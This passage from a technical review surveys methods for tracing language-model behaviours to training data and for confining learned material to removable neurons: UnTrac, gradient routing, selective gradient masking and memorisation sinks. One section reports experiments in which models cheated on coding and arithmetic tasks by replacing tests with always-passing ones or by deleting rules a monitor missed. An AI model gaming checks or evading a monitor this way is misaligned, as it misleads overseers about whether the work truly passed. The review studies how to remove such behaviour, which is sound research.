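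Moving the model a long way along the estimated direction exaggerates the trait, so a researcher can see what it is. A smaller, carefully chosen move can remove the trait, and if the estimate is accurate, this should leave the model's other abilities intact. The method suits a diffuse signal because researchers don't have to identify which examples carried it. However, anything else the datasets all share, such as the teacher's writing style, might be hard to distinguish from the trait.

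### From documents to regions of the corpus

When single documents are too interchangeable or their effects too small to measure, a researcher can ask which kinds of document contribute to a behaviour. Isonuma and Titov did this in 2024 for toxic, biased and false text. They pre-trained a 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT on eight corpora, including books, news, Wikipedia and web pages.

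To measure each corpus's true effect, they retrained the model without that corpus. They kept the number of training steps the same, because otherwise a large corpus would look important merely because removing it shortened the training. They then tried to predict these effects with UnTrac, a method that makes the finished model unlearn one corpus by training it in reverse, so that it gets worse at predicting that text. If the model also gets worse at predicting toxic text, the corpus probably contributed to toxicity. A faster variant unlearns the toxic text once and checks which corpora the model has become worse at predicting.

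With corpora of equal size, UnTrac's estimates had a correlation of 0.42 with the true effects on toxic text, and the faster variant's had 0.37. Correlations for the other methods, including influence functions, ranged from −0.12 to 0.21. Only UnTrac detected that a general web crawl and the collection of books had the most influence on toxicity.

A correlation of 0.42 is modest, and the comparison favours Isonuma and Titov's methods because they chose their settings using the toxic text. For false answers, UnTrac reached only 0.31, and the best of the older methods did about as well as its faster variant. The experiment is better evidence that corpora differ in their influence than that unlearning measures those differences accurately.

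Matlin and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance*, apply the idea to a much larger model, OLMo 3 7B, and divide the data much more finely. They add up influence scores within each of 576 bins, where each bin combines a topic and a format. One bin might contain health pages written as questions and answers, and another health pages written as news. They check the results by unlearning.

Averaging scores over many documents reduces noise. Suppose the average document in a bin has a true influence of 0.1, but each estimate has a random error of about 10. A single score is useless, but the average over a million documents has an error of only about 0.01. But errors that affect all documents in the same way do not cancel. If a method overrates short texts, as the influence scores in Sindlinger and colleagues' study seemed to, a bin full of short pages will look too important.

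Bins also help with redundancy, as long as the documents that can replace each other are in the same bin. If A and B are both health pages, removing the whole bin reveals their effect of 20 points, but if one is a health page and the other a crime story, removing either bin alone changes nothing. Adding up influence scores can miss the effect even within a bin, because a million replaceable documents may each score close to zero. Unlearning is a valuable check because it acts on the whole bin at once. It is weaker evidence than retraining, however, because Boglioni and colleagues found that unlearning can suppress a behaviour without removing what the model has stored.

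The bins also have to suit the behaviour. Topic bins would work poorly for Vetter and colleagues' sarcasm features, whose pages covered many subjects. When models wrote the training data, grouping examples by the model that wrote them may work better, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2.

### Missing data, missing checkpoints and the cost of retraining

Outsiders can't do any of this with most models' pre-training data, because the developers have not released it. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) lists the open corpus Dolma as the pre-training data for its OLMo models, but for a model built on Llama 3 8B it lists the fine-tuning data and leaves the pre-training entry blank. Searching a substitute corpus, as Vetter and colleagues did, cannot show what the model trained on. If another company's model generated the fine-tuning answers,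 tracing a trait further back would also require that company's data.

Some methods also need checkpoints from different points in training. TracIn, one of the methods that Isonuma and Titov tested, adds up a comparison of gradients over the checkpoints:

score = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × training gradient · test gradient)

A researcher who has only the final model can calculate only the last term. In Isonuma and Titov's tests with corpora of equal size, using several checkpoints instead of one raised the correlation with the true effects from −0.12 to 0.21 for toxic text and from 0.16 to 0.59 for false answers, but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.08 for gender bias. Developers who did not save checkpoints can recover them only by repeating the training, and an exact repeat requires the original data order and random seeds.

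Isonuma and Titov chose such a small model because finding the true effects by retraining takes so much compute. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU-hours per model. At that rate, leaving out each of the 576 bins in turn would take about 11.5 million GPU-hours, and OLMo 3 7B was trained on far more text than their models were. Even then, the results would miss bins that can replace each other. Finding those would require leaving out bins two at a time, and there are 165,600 pairs.

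## Training a model so that data and neurons stay linked

A developer who controls the training run can decide beforehand which neurons a given kind of text may change, instead of working out afterwards which ones it shaped. After training, they can switch those neurons off and measure what the model loses. The aim is to confine what the model learns from that text to the chosen neurons, whereas an ordinarily trained model may store it in several places.

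### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, multiplies the gradient by a mask m that depends on the example. In its simplest form,

change in weight = −learning rate × m × gradient

Suppose a virology page gives a gradient of −0.4 for a weight in the chosen neurons and −0.6 for a weight elsewhere. With a learning rate of 0.1 and masks of 1 and 0, the first weight rises by 0.04 and the second stays the same. The mask affects only the weight updates, so the model still uses all its neurons to predict the page.

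The team first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They labelled every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland (about a fifth of the data) and added new neurons to some layers. For selected tokens in the labelled stories, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons did most of the learning. After training, they deleted the new neurons, repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning on other stories, and measured how much worse the model had become at predicting the forest stories.

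They then trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they ablated those neurons, fine-tuned the model on general text, and retrained it on two bioweapon-related documents to see whether the knowledge came back. The table gives the rise in loss after the ablation and after the retraining.

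| Test text | Rise after ablation | Rise after fine-tuning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Text related to bioweapons | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| The same text without the 20 tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Ablation alone hurt the model's performance on general text more than on the bioweapons text, so the rest of the model had come to rely on the chosen neurons for much more than virology. The damage looks specific to virology only after the repair. Choosing the neurons in advance therefore does not guarantee that they hold only what the developer intended.

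### Absorption and incomplete labels

If a developer can label every virology page, filtering, which deletes the labelled pages, is hard to improve on. In the forest experiment, it was the method most resistant to retraining. But a filter leaves every unlabelled virology page in the data, where it can change any weight. When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of what the model had learned about forests than filtering did, though it also made predictions on other stories worse.

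Cloud and colleagues explain this by absorption, in which unlabelled but related text also ends up training the chosen neurons. Training on labelled pages first makes those neurons good at predicting virology text. They are then active on unlabelled virology pages too, and because they already predict the text fairly well, training on those pages changes the other neurons less. For example, if the chosen neurons raise the probability of the correct next token from 0.2 to 0.8, the gradient on its logit falls to a quarter of its former size.

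Absorption can happen only if the chosen neurons take part in predicting unlabelled text. The team found no absorption in DEMix, a rival design in which each layer uses one module for labelled text and another for everything else.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It sets aside some attention heads as well as MLP neurons, and treats each of three kinds of text differently.

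| Text | Parts used for prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole model | Only the chosen ones |
| Labelled as wanted | Everything except the chosen parts | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All |

Training on wanted text without the chosen parts makes the rest of the model less dependent on them. The method also masks the gradients of the weights themselves, whereas the earlier method blocked gradients at the activations. Blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation a_i stops updates to its gate and input vectors, but not to its output vector w_i, whose gradient does not pass through a_i. Under the earlier method, an unwanted page could therefore still change the output vectors of neurons outside the chosen group. Masking the weight gradients prevents this.

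To measure how much escapes, the team trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted category. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 1 by definition. Leakage was lower in larger models, although even the largest model was tiny.

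In a more realistic test, the unwanted category was biology on Wikipedia, as labelled by Wikipedia's own topic classifier. At equal loss on other topics, the ablated model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. This is presumably because filters keep articles on other subjects that contain some biology. The ablated model took 350 fine-tuning steps to relearn biology, as did the model trained with the strictest filter, while a model that had unlearned biology after training took 50. The method needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. Spanish and biology are harmless stand-ins, and the team did not test knowledge of actual weapons.

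Routing also outperformed filtering in larger models when labels were missing. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave an 800-million-parameter model separate groups of neurons for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With half of all labels removed, the model without the relevant neurons predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. With complete labels, routing performed similarly to filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

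The evidence that absorption causes this advantage is weaker. Shilov and colleagues gave their trained model unlabelled text and found that Spanish mostly changed the chosen weights, but the updates it made to the other weights were almost as large as those from English. They suggest that the direction of an update may matter more than its size. Roland and colleagues have not tested the absorption explanation directly. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss subtle cases, which may also be the ones least like the labelled examples. They list such errors as an open problem in their summary of the work.

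### Labelling a behaviour instead of a topic

Unaligned behaviour often lacks the recognisable vocabulary that virology has. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking. They added two groups of neurons to every MLP of a finished model and trained only those. Answers that a monitor flagged as cheating could change only one group, while all other answers could change both. After training, they deleted the group that had learned from flagged answers.

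In one task, Qwen3-8B had to combine numbers to reach a target, and returned both its solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, which the monitor detected, or by deleting the rule that each number be used once, which the monitor missed. When the team penalised flagged answers, the model switched to deleting the rule in about 26% of answers. With routing, it cheated in up to 38% of answers before ablation and almost none afterwards. Ablating one group without routing first left the rate at about 22%.

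That experiment is poor evidence for absorption because the undetectable kinds of cheating never became common during training. The model was already getting full reward from the detectable kind, so learning another would have added little reward.

A second experiment avoids this problem by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of coding transcripts. Half of them contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, whereas a model trained with every cheating transcript removed cheated on about 30% of them.

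This result is impressive for removal but bad for attribution. Ablation reduced the rate to zero, but by the counterfactual standard it should have reduced it to only about 30%, so the result exaggerates how much the cheating transcripts contributed. The comparison used one random seed, and most of the methods had similarly low rates without the instruction to cheat.

Ward and colleagues caution that the chosen neurons may make cheating so predictable that unlabelled examples cause smaller updates everywhere. They distinguish this from absorption, where a larger share of each update goes to the chosen neurons. In small exploratory tests, they did not see the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

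### Set-aside neurons for single documents

Routing by category requires someone to decide before training what is unwanted. The method in *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) needs only an identifier for each passage, because it is meant to isolate text that a model memorises word for word.

The first method tried was a strict division in which repeated passages could change only the memorisation neurons and all other text could change only the general neurons. The model learned more slowly because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Removing the memorisation neurons also made the model worse at predicting new text, because the two groups had been active together throughout training and had come to depend on each other.

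Their solution was to train a shared 70% of the MLP neurons on every passage. The other 30% formed a pool of "sinks", and each passage's identifier switched on a fixed subset of them. Training on other passages tends to overwrite whatever the shared neurons memorise from one passage. A passage's sinks are active less often on other text, so what they memorise lasts longer. Once the sinks can reproduce the passage, further training on it does little to make the shared neurons learn it again.

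In a small model that saw 100 stories 128 times each, turning off the sinks raised the loss on those stories from almost zero to about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorised them. The model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinarily trained one. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, turning off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The method still worked when up to 10% of the identifiers for repeated passages were wrong, but it worked much less well at 50%.

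A year later, the same three researchers (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extended this to individual sources in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article's title determined which 100 sinks were active. To remove an article, they switched on the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own. The model then lost most of the facts that only the removed article contained and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article.

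This comes closest to linking neurons to a document, but it links each document to a combination of neurons rather than a single one. With 100 of 8,000 sinks active per article, each sink is active for about 1.25% of the articles, or 75,000 of them, so knowing that one sink contributed to an answer would narrow the search very little. But two articles share only about one sink per layer on average, so the full set of 100 is practically unique to its article.

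Ghosal and colleagues suggest that researchers could also use the design to attribute outputs to the data responsible for them. If a false claim appears in only one article, researchers could measure the claim's probability with that article's sinks on, then off, and compare the two. They would still need a way to choose which of the six million articles to test.

### What removable neurons can attribute

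Sinks are much less promising for traits, because anything that many sources reinforce goes into the shared neurons by design. A villain persona learned from thousands of stories would probably end up there, so turning off the sinks for any one story would leave the persona intact.

Routing by category can cover a trait that the model learns from many documents, but the developer has to think of the trait before training and recognise it in the data. Few people would have guessed that bad medical advice needed to be labelled as villainous. Deception is even harder to label because it may not be evident from the text alone. The unwanted material may also overlap with material the model needs, since a model has to learn about manipulation to warn users about it.

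Even when routing works, deleting a group of neurons shows only the combined effect of all the text that trained them. If deleting the virology neurons stops the model from giving a dangerous answer, the developer knows which category of text to examine, but not which pages in it mattered.

Routing could still let a developer run one test of the medical case with one pre-training run instead of two. They could route text about villains to chosen neurons, then ablate those neurons in a copy of the model to approximate a model trained without that text. They could then fine-tune both models on the bad medical advice and compare their misalignment rates. The comparison would be valid only if the ablated model resembled one that had never seen the text, which was not true of Ward and colleagues' coding model. The separation would also have to persist through the training that turns a pre-trained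 model into an assistant, and Roland and colleagues do not yet know whether it does.
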